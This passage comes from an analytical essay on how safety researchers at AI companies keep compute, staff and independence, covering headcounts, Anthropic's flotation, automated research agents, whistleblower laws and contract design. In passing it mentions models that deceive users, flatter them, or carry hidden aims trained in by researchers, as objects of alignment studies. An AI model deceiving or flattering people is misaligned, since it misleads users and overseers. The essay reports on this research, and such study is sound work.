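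Researchers on slow projects can publish along the way. OpenAI's Superalignment team released its experiments on supervising stronger models five months after it started. But OpenAI disbanded the team five months later, so an early paper is not much protection by itself. The need for early papers can also lead researchers to choose questions they can answer with today's models and put off those that matter only for later ones.

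Established scientists can more easily defend a project that has produced nothing yet, because they have a reputation from earlier work. Sutskever, for example, was famous long before he worked on superalignment. This makes senior researchers the natural leaders of slow projects, but it also leaves those projects vulnerable if they leave.

Under the new publication rules, a six-month embargo doubles the wait for a paper that took six months to write, but adds only a sixth to the wait for one that took three years. By the time an embargoed paper about a current model appears, the company may have replaced the model. A complete ban hurts slow research more than quick research, because the author loses three years of evidence instead of six months.

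Companies also give more credit for work that outsiders can quickly understand, such as a test that catches a new model misbehaving. Rohin Shah's account of DeepMind's safety team, which increasingly prefers product improvements to papers, also suggests this. The objection is therefore mostly right about junior researchers, who lack a reputation from earlier work. They can reduce the risk by joining a respected senior colleague's project, or by combining slow research with quicker, publishable work. Both options leave them less free to choose a slow problem of their own.

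## How growth, stock listings and automated research change the balance

Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 later that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. By 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even if all 300 had stayed, they would now make up less than 6% of the staff. The customs that protect slow research depend on staff who would object if it were cut, and most of the staff are now newcomers. Compute budgets have also grown, Anthropic has sold shares to the public, and AI agents have begun to do some of the research.

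### Safety staff in a growing workforce

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compared the investment in safety jobs at the leading AI companies to "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making models more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short notice of the column, reports Olson's rough estimate of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together.

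Of the four, only OpenAI has an earlier figure for comparison. Pasricha reports that it had about 770 employees in 2023. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of the year, so it must have had a little over 4,000 at the time.

| Company and date | Safety staff | All staff | Share | Source and method |
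|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | About 30 | About 770 | 4% | Kokotajlo's estimate of people working on AGI safety |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | About 200 | A little over 4,000 | Just under 5% | Olson's count of full-time safety staff |
| Four companies, March 2026 | About 373 | More than 11,000 | 3.4% | Olson's count of full-time safety staff |

On these figures, OpenAI's safety staff grew slightly faster than the company. But Kokotajlo counted only people concerned with AGI, while Olson's category, which Mentat notes has no clear definition, probably includes many people who work on the safety of current products. The share doing long-horizon research may well have fallen. OpenAI's total headcount is also uncertain. More than 10,000 people listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn in the summer of 2026, and 200 safety staff would be only 2% of that number.

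If OpenAI doubles its workforce, it would have to hire nearly 200 more safety staff within a year to keep their share the same. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so most of the recruits would have to be beginners. A team can keep its share of the headcount this way and still have fewer people whose departure would worry an executive.

Published research is another rough measure. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had an AI model classify the titles of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by DeepMind, the latest from 2025. The proportion about safety fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Readers pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site, which Finke had not searched. They also said that companies rarely publish their best capabilities research, so publications can't show how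 researchers divide their time. Finke accepts that Anthropic's product teams may just have more to announce than before. The safety researchers Finke knows at DeepMind seem to find it harder than those elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish.

Rapid hiring also makes a single resignation easier to absorb. At a company that hires 22 people for every one who leaves, as Anthropic did in 2025, managers are used to reorganising teams every few weeks.

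Growth doesn't have to weaken a safety team, though. In an earlier example, the team's departure made each of 100 capabilities researchers 3 percentage points more likely to quit, so the company expected to lose three of them, at a cost of $20 million each. If the company grows to 1,000 capabilities researchers who care just as much, it can expect to lose 30, at a cost of $600 million. Growth alone would leave the team worse off only if the newcomers brought the average increase below 0.3 percentage points, a tenth of what it was.

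The team would also get less compute if each departure cost the company less. If the added risk fell to 0.3 points and the cost of a departure fell to $5 million, the company would again expect to lose three colleagues, at a total cost of only $15 million. An even split would then give the team $35 million of compute instead of $57.5 million.

So far, concern about safety does not seem to have become much less common among employees. Almost 10% of Anthropic's employees on LinkedIn signed "Pacing the Frontier". Curi reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company. OpenAI said that its policy positions depended on what it saw in its own technology. But these disputes were about politics, and every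 employee could follow them in the news, whereas a newcomer on a product team may not know that a long-horizon safety team exists.

### What a fifth of the compute now costs

A promise of a fixed share of the compute budget costs more to keep as the budget grows. A fifth of a $300 million budget is $60 million. Under the condition c ≤ δB, with δ at 0.9, a company will keep that promise if the researchers' cooperation is worth at least $67 million a year. If the budget grows to $3 billion, the same share costs $600 million, and cooperation must be worth at least $667 million a year for the company to keep its promise.

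Real budgets are much larger than that. Brockman expected OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. A fifth of that is $10 billion, so the researchers' cooperation would have to be worth $11.1 billion a year, or about $56 million for each of the 200 safety staff in Olson's count.

Expected growth can lead a company to break a promise while keeping it is still cheap. Suppose cooperation is worth $100 million a year, so the company will pay at most $90 million. The budget starts at $300 million and triples every year, as OpenAI's computing capacity roughly did from 2023 to 2025. If the company has promised the team a fifth of the budget, the promise costs $60 million in the first year and $180 million in the second. Both sides can see that the company won't pay in the second year, so the team has no reason to cooperate then, whatever the company does in the first. The company therefore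 has nothing to lose by breaking its promise in the first year, even though $60 million is below its limit. If nobody knows when the cost will pass the limit, the promise may last for a while, but this uncertainty has the same effect as a lower δ.

The team could ask for a fixed amount instead. The company would be willing to pay $60 million every year, but that sum would fall from 20% of the budget in the first year to 6.7% in the second and 2.2% in the third. Researchers then have to choose between a share of the budget that executives will not honour and a fixed amount that soon pays for only a small fraction of the company's chips.

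Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That total excludes chips that serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute was presumably smaller. The estimate covers a single week and does not separate long-horizon research from work on current models. Anthropic never promised 20%, but if 6% is typical of a company with many safety-minded employees, 20% looks very hard to reach.

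*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company measures compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company will let outside evaluators monitor such figures. If the evaluators regularly publish the share of compute that goes to safety, researchers could detect a cut within months. That would reduce n, the number of years it takes to detect a breach, in the condition c ≤ δⁿB, so the company would have reason to keep more expensive promises.

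The value of cooperation may also grow along with the budget. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. If some customers choose Anthropic because they trust its safety work, a scandal that destroyed their trust would now cost the company far more. If B grows as fast as c, the promise will be no harder to keep than before. Growth may therefore not always undermine informal promises, but this argument applies best to safety work that customers notice. They have less reason to change supplier over research on models that don't exist yet.

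Executives' willingness to give safety researchers compute also depends on who has to give it up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to make catastrophe less likely while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. Taking chips from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but also delays the better models customers want. Taking chips from customers instead doesn't change when new capabilities arrive.

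In one version of the model, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. Moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51%. The best plan Gan tested that also takes chips from capabilities research comes within one percentage point of that figure. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

Gan's result suggests that a safety team could keep its allies by asking for chips that are used to serve customers. Capabilities researchers may not support a request that takes their own chips, but they would lose nothing from this one. Executives would probably resist, because they would lose sales immediately and, unlike Gan's regulator, they have profits to protect.

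### Anthropic's flotation and its employees' shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the employees' combined stake at $232 billion, an average of almost $44 million each.

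That average may be misleading because the $232 billion may include the shares of the seven co-founders. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Those shares were worth about $20 billion per founder at the offer price of $83. If the total does include them, everyone else's holdings average between $13 million and $17.5 million, depending on which day's share price the total uses. Recent recruits presumably have much less.

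Dempsey expected public shareholders to turn executives' attention away from safety, but at Anthropic they can't do this by voting. A single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and Anthropic warned investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, Anthropic says that a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must weigh its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects.

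Investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to pay staff in shares or raise money for chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while it had $131 billion in hand before it went public. Revenue will cover part of the difference, but executives may need to return to investors for the rest, so they have reason to care what investors think.

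The staff are now important investors. If executives delayed a model to give safety researchers more time and the share price fell by 5%, employees would lose $11.6 billion in total. Staff with that much money in shares might revolt against executives who put safety ahead of growth, as OpenAI's staff did against their board in 2023. Executives could anticipate this when deciding whether to delay the model.

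Shares can also make people more independent. For example, a veteran with $10 million in vested shares and $2 million still to vest would lose $2 million by resigning, as would a recruit whose only shares are $2 million that have not vested. Before the company is listed, the veteran cannot be sure of selling the vested shares. Afterwards, the veteran can sell them, live on the money and accept the loss of the rest. The recruit has no vested shares to sell, and would give up $4 million by leaving if the share price doubled.

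A stock listing therefore mainly frees the longest-serving employees. They are more likely to know how executives have treated safety research over the years, and outsiders are more likely to listen to them. But Anthropic has hired most of its staff recently, and many of these newer employees now have a stronger reason to stay and avoid trouble. Safety research may also suffer if veterans use their freedom to leave, because they are best placed to defend it.

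Rules on selling can postpone this freedom. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company planned to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering, but was considering longer lock-ups than usual (periods when insiders may not sell). On the day Anthropic went public, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* asked what the new wealth would mean for the company. Two weeks of trading were not enough to answer that, especially if many employees could not yet sell most of their shares.

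We know more about how people behaved as the flotation approached. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks warned publicly about human extinction in September, three months after Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing. Jacob Coxon resigned two months before his first shares were due. OpenAI's employees also had valuable shares, yet Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that they sided with Anthropic against their own leadership in their political donations. Shares clearly did not silence everyone, but employees who decide to keep quiet leave no public trace, so outspoken people will always dominate the evidence.

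Anthropic itself may have become more cautious about what it says. Mowshowitz thinks it used its filing to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal business. But Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic also warned in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, so the warning does not show that Anthropic will spend money on reducing those risks.

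Soon after its flotation, Anthropic revealed on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model to improve security. Four days later, its shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The short delay does not seem to have alarmed investors, but they might react differently to a request to devote a fifth of the company's chips to research that could take five years.

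Anthropic also planned a class of voting shares for employees other than its founders. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these as carrying tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues, and Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The shares give staff some formal power, but not over research budgets. Staff could use that power to defend safety or to stop the trust from slowing the company down.

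OpenAI has not yet gone public. Nolan reported in September that the company was aiming for a valuation above $1 trillion but that its timetable had slipped. Parekh (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that by late October observers expected the listing in 2027. Until then, OpenAI's employees can't sell their shares on a public market, and a controversy that delayed the listing could cost them money.

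### AI agents as substitute safety researchers

Safety researchers are hard to replace as long as their work requires people. In August 2026, Anthropic tested how much of that work AI agents could do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in small open models, the agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

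The researchers had given the agents problems with a clear measure of success, so an agent could try a method, check whether the model deceived people less often, and try again. Many safety tasks have this form, including reducing a known fault or comparing versions of a training method. A company with enough chips can now hand much of this work to agents.

Agents are much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by giving models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asking which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times out of 20, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from luck.

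Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two models scored near chance, and OpenAI's latest flagship scored below it. Models had become much better at mathematics and programming in the meantime, so this kind of judgement does not seem to improve with general progress. The experts sometimes disagreed with one another, which suggests that training a model to make these choices will be difficult.

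Long-horizon research includes both kinds of task. Once someone has decided to study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, agents can run the experiments and measure how well each method works. They can also practise finding a hidden aim that researchers have trained into a model, because the researchers know the answer. But nobody can yet measure whether a method will work on a model several generations away. Someone has to judge which of today's experiments are good evidence about that model, which is close to what TASTE tests.

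Automation probably weakens junior researchers' bargaining power more than senior researchers'. Suppose a company would lose $90 million a year if a team of six left. AI agents then take over the routine experiments, while two senior members choose the questions and check the answers. The company can now lose the four junior members at little cost, but losing the senior pair would still cost it most of the $90 million. The pair may also be able to ask for more compute, since their agents need it. If companies stop hiring junior researchers, fewer people will gain the experience to replace the senior ones.

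An executive might also overestimate the agents. The August results are easy to present as proof that machines outperform safety researchers, while a poor choice of research question may not become obvious for years. The executive could then dismiss the whole team and discover the mistake only when a more capable model behaved in ways nobody had studied.

Replacing people with agents also makes safety research more dependent on compute. A company that loses a safety team can continue some of the team's work only by giving compute to agents, and there may be nobody left to request it. In the July week that Anthropic measured, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research compute, twice as much as safety work did. The two categories may overlap, because agents can also work on safety.

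### When companies can replace capabilities researchers

Much of a safety team's leverage comes from colleagues in capabilities research who might leave with it, and companies are trying hard to automate those colleagues' work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company's main business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and it warns that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

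The testing nonprofit METR found signs that AI is already speeding up AI development. Its researchers studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI's help explained much of the difference (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

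In the example of borrowed leverage, the safety team's departure would cost the company $25 million a year, plus another $60 million because three capabilities researchers would follow. If agents cut the cost of losing each of those researchers from $20 million to $2 million, the total loss falls from $85 million to $31 million. If a rival offers the team $30 million, splitting the difference evenly between that offer and the company's loss then gives the team $30.5 million of compute instead of $57.5 million. If losing each researcher cost less than about $1.7 million, the company would rather lose the team than match the offer. The rival would have similar agents, so its offer would probably fall as well.

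This would remove the main protection for safety researchers whose own departure would do the company little harm. Support from well-known capabilities researchers, or a letter signed by hundreds of them, would no longer help much. Executives might still fund safety research because they believed in it or feared public criticism, but they would no longer need to fund it to keep the people who build their models.

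AI companies still act as if they need these researchers. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on staff in the first half of 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI kept hiring. Faster progress can make the remaining experts more valuable for a time. If a researcher directing agents gets twice as much done, the company loses twice as much when that researcher leaves, unless a colleague can direct the same agents equally well. Judging which capabilities projects to pursue may be as hard to automate as judging safety proposals. But capabilities researchers can often test an idea against a benchmark within weeks, which gives agents a better chance to learn from the results.

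Dempsey predicted in early 2026 that safety talent would remain scarce for only 12 to 18 months, or until sometime between early 2027 and that autumn. By December 2026, the forecast had partly held up. Anthropic had gone public, as Dempsey thought at least one of the two companies would, and agents could beat experienced researchers at fixing measurable faults. But companies still had trouble finding people who could run a safety project, and the TASTE results give little reason to expect agents to fill that gap by autumn 2027. Dempsey's estimate looks reasonable for junior researchers who mostly run experiments that others have designed. Senior researchers probably have longer, unless their employers decide too early that they can do without them.

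## How informal protection compares with formal mechanisms

Researchers who expect to become easier to replace have a reason to trade their leverage for a written arrangement that a court or regulator would enforce. Whether this is a good trade depends on who can withdraw the protection, how people would notice a breach, how much it costs to enforce, whether it lasts after the researcher who won it leaves, and how quickly it adapts when the research changes.

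An informal promise's only advantage over a formal mechanism is speed. A manager who likes a result can double a team's chips the same afternoon, without legal review. But any later executive can withdraw the promise, and often only the team can tell that the company has delivered less than it promised. Researchers must risk their jobs to enforce the promise, and it may lapse when the person who backed it loses influence, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI.

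### Reserving compute or money

An enforceable compute commitment needs an amount, an agreed way to measure it and an outside auditor. No AI company is publicly known to have signed one. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had an amount but no agreed way to measure it and no auditor. Anthropic measures the share of its research compute that goes to safety but has not committed to a specific one.

An endowment goes further because the company gives the money to a separate body, which invests it and spends the income. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton began this way in 1930, with a gift of $5 million. Albert Einstein worked there from 1933 until he died in 1955, and spent much of that time on a unified theory of physics that never succeeded. No manager could cut his project to pay for one that was more fashionable or better.

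Endowments suit research that mainly needs salaries. OpenAI's pledge may have been worth $1 billion. If the company had put that amount into a fund that spent 4% a year, researchers would have $40 million a year indefinitely. That is less than 0.1% of what OpenAI is expected to spend on computing in 2026. An independent fund also has no right to examine a company's unreleased models.

A reserved budget inside the company avoids the problem of access. But the board that reserves the money can usually reverse that decision, unless the company gives someone else a veto.

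### Protecting the researchers themselves

Academic tenure protects a professor's job and choice of research topic. Under principles that American professors and colleges agreed on in 1940, a university has up to seven years to decide whether to keep an academic permanently. After that, it can dismiss the academic only for adequate cause, such as serious misconduct, or in a financial emergency. A tenured professor can therefore spend ten years on one problem, but still has to obtain the computing power to work on it.

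Most American companies can dismiss employees at any time without giving a reason. A company could offer safety researchers something like tenure, but at Anthropic's average staff cost of about $1.2 million a year, a 25-year guarantee would commit the company to $30 million per researcher. A five-year guarantee would cost $6 million and still outlast a three-year project.

Tenure can also weaken. In 2015, Wisconsin's lawmakers removed it from state law and left it to the state university's governing board, while making it easier to dismiss professors when the university cut programmes.

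A contract can protect the freedom to publish or restrict it, depending on its terms. When a company pays for university research, the contract commonly gives it a month or more to check a paper for trade secrets or inventions it wants to patent, but no veto. In the 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, signed a contract that required a drug company's consent to publish. She found that cheaper versions of its thyroid drug worked equally well, and in 1995 the company used this clause to block her paper. Informal pressure, in the form of public criticism, helped get the paper published two years later.

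Works councils give staff a say before managers act. German employees can elect one in most workplaces with five or more staff, and the employer pays its costs. A German council has a strong say over working hours and monitoring software, but much less over investment. Dutch companies must ask their councils for advice on major investments and reorganisations. If managers reject the advice, they usually have to wait a month before going ahead, and the council can go to court during that time.

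A Dutch-style council might have delayed the break-up of OpenAI's Superalignment team and made executives explain it, if the change counted as a major reorganisation. It could not have forced OpenAI to give the team 20% of the compute. Roy Bahat, who proposed works councils for AI companies, argues in Brookings that companies can move faster if they share power with staff in a structured way, contrary to the worry that councils would slow them down. That argument may persuade executives, but it will not reassure researchers who think the companies are already moving too fast.

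Since 1935, American law has barred employers from setting up or funding bodies that deal with them on behalf of staff over pay and working conditions. A council set up by the company to discuss only research priorities might be lawful, but staff who also wanted to bargain over pay or working conditions would probably need an independent union.

| Protection | Who can withdraw it | How a breach comes to light | Cost of enforcement | After its champion leaves | Speed of change |
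|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal promise | Any later executive | The team notices, if anyone does | A researcher's job | Often lapses | Immediate |
| Audited compute commitment | Both sides, by agreement | The next audit | A lawsuit, unless the company pays a deposit | Lasts until it expires | Slow for the amount, fast for methods if researchers choose them |
| Endowment | Rarely anyone but a court | Published accounts | Low, since the money has already moved | Continues | Slow |
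| Contractual right to publish | Both sides, by agreement | The author knows at once | A lawsuit or arbitration | Ends with the author's job | At renewal |
| Tenure | The university, for cause or in an emergency | The professor knows at once | A hearing, then perhaps a lawsuit | Protects other tenured staff | Very slow |
| Works council | Lawmakers | Managers have to consult it | Low for staff | Continues through elections | Weeks or months |
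| Whistleblower law | Lawmakers | An employee reports it | Often years in court | Continues | Years |

### From "Right to Warn" to California's SB 53

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried to turn their informal leverage into formal rights by publishing an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (described in Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The signers complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protected reports of illegal conduct, and the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal.

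The letter asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed, but it did not ask for chips or staff.

California granted part of this in September 2025 by enacting SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents the law's protections as a response to the concerns of staff at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind.

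SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives special rights to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, even if the company has broken no law. The danger must be one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

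Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. This meets much of the letter's second demand. But SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who warns a journalist about catastrophic risk, though such protection was the letter's boldest request.

Observers disagree about how many employees SB 53 covers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* is less critical and suggests that the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, although a court may have to decide. The law does not cover contractors, even though companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Employees whom SB 53 does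 not cover can rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53 itself.

If employees who sue for retaliation show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is an important advantage because a company's motive is otherwise very hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her objections were unrelated to her firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because her reported concerns were not about an incident that could kill 50 people.

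The law might not help the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October. They had worked with outside safety groups, and the law does not list such groups among the people to whom employees may report. It also would not usually protect a researcher who complained that a team had too few chips, because a shortage of compute is neither illegal nor, by itself, a specific danger to the public.

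A company could change that by putting a compute commitment into the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. Any employee could then report a shortfall as a breach. But only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while OpenAI's pledge would have cost about $100 million a year in revenue even on a modest reading. The company could also remove the commitment, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

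The penalty for retaliation is smaller still. LawAI puts the fine at up to $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

### Federal proposals and European rules

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold than SB 53 by protecting employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring 50 possible victims. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. A researcher who earned $1 million a year and spent two years out of work could receive $4 million.

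The bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered this its best chance of reaching a vote.

A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect employees who report breaches of federal AI law and require large developers to hire licensed auditors. For three years, it would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies SB 53 as one of the laws most likely to be affected. Congress could therefore remove some of the protection that researchers gained from California, though that would take more than an executive's decision. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a much wider ten-year ban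 on state AI laws.

The European Union has larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine general-purpose models and fine their developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). If Anthropic's revenue continued at its rate from the first half of 2026, 3% of its annual turnover would be almost $1 billion.

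From the same date, EU whistleblower law covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, though some member states may be slow to apply it. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office aims to explain what it has done about a report within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That is quick for a regulator, but a company could approve one or two quarterly compute budgets in that time.

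Most long-horizon safety researchers at the leading companies work in California or London, so they would get little protection from these rules. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, American workers can use the reporting channel, but the AI Office cannot protect them from retaliation.

The EU also comes closest to a rule about resources. Under its Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, companies are expected to give the people responsible for managing serious risks appropriate staff, money and compute. METR's (2025) outline of a compliant safety framework has a heading for these resources. But the Code sets no amount, and developers may comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A company could meet the Code's expectation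 by funding tests of its current models.

### The December deadline for internal safety teams

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an AI safety accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December the White House published dates for carrying it out. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance.

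The AI labs' commitments to hire safety auditors are voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and the auditors have no deadline. Like California's law, the federal whistleblower bill and the EU's rules, the commitments do not reserve a budget for long-horizon research. The new monitoring teams could even hurt that research, because the quickest way to staff them is to reassign people who already understand model safety.

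The auditors could be more useful, if companies also asked them to report how much compute goes to long-horizon research.

### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

A company can remove a safety commitment even after putting it in writing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safety measures the company would require as its models became more powerful. It included a commitment to stop developing a model if the company could not control its risks. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make everyone less safe, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

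The commitment had lasted less than two and a half years. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons, which the company was also free to rewrite, lasted almost seven. Putting a promise in an official document evidently does not make it durable.

But Anthropic's policy was formal only in appearance. The company wrote it, judged its own compliance and could amend it, and outsiders had no right to make the company pause. Anthropic could withdraw the protection itself, much as an executive can withdraw an informal promise. The policy's removal is therefore strong evidence against relying on company policies, but much weaker evidence against relying on contracts or laws that someone else can enforce.

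The pledge was also easy to make while Anthropic's models were far from the danger that would require a pause. Keeping it became harder as that danger approached, which gave executives a reason to remove the pledge before anyone could ask them to honour it. A research budget that the company pays from the first quarter avoids part of this problem, because the researchers have at least received some money if the company later withdraws.

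Anthropic's reasoning may have been correct, in which case an enforceable pledge would have lasted longer and done harm. The argument is weaker against a guaranteed research budget, because a company that spent 5% of its compute on safety would be unlikely to lose the market to its rivals. It would be stronger if the share were 20%. Anthropic also delayed its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, nine months after it had dropped the pledge, so it was still willing to slow down without a formal commitment, at least for a short time.

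### Why contracts handle open-ended research badly

A court can count chips, salaries and months, but it can't easily decide whether a research project is still promising or whether a manager cancelled it in good faith. If a contract requires countable results, such as four papers a year, researchers will choose projects that meet that target.

A contract signed in July 2023 could also hardly have required OpenAI to hide its models' chains of thought from users, because the company did not release its first reasoning model until 2024.

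The best contract for slow research therefore guarantees resources and lets researchers decide how to use them. Much will still depend on the company's goodwill, because it can deliver all the promised chips but refuse to hire the engineers who would run the experiments.

A contract can also weaken the informal promises around it. In the earlier example, a team's full cooperation was worth $100 million a year and, with δ at 0.9, the company would keep a promise that cost up to $90 million a year. Suppose the team wins a contract for $40 million of compute, and would then continue to do work worth $70 million a year even if the company broke every informal promise. Only the remaining $30 million depends on the company keeping those promises, so it will keep informal promises that cost at most 0.9 × $30 million, or $27 million a year.

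The most the team can rely on has fallen from $90 million to $67 million. But if executives think the relationship may soon end and δ drops to 0.54, the informal promise alone can support only $54 million, while the contract and the informal extras together can support about $56 million. A contract is most useful to researchers who expect to lose their leverage, as long as they sign it before executives expect this too.

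### OpenAI's 20% pledge as an enforceable clause

OpenAI could have written its 2023 pledge like this:

> (1) From 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2027, the company will continuously supply the research programme with 20% of the computing capacity it had secured on 5 July 2023. Schedule A lists that capacity, adjusted for the speed of each type of chip. (2) The programme covers research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Testing, filtering and monitoring current products do not count. (3) An outside auditor will publish the amount delivered within 30 days of the end of each quarter. (4) Before each year begins, the company will deposit the market price of that year's compute with an independent trustee. The trustee will return the money as the auditor confirms delivery, and will spend any remainder on compute for the same research elsewhere. (5) The trustee may enforce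 this agreement, which remains in force if any researcher leaves or any team closes. The researchers may change their methods, but changing the amount of compute requires the agreement of both the trustee and the company.

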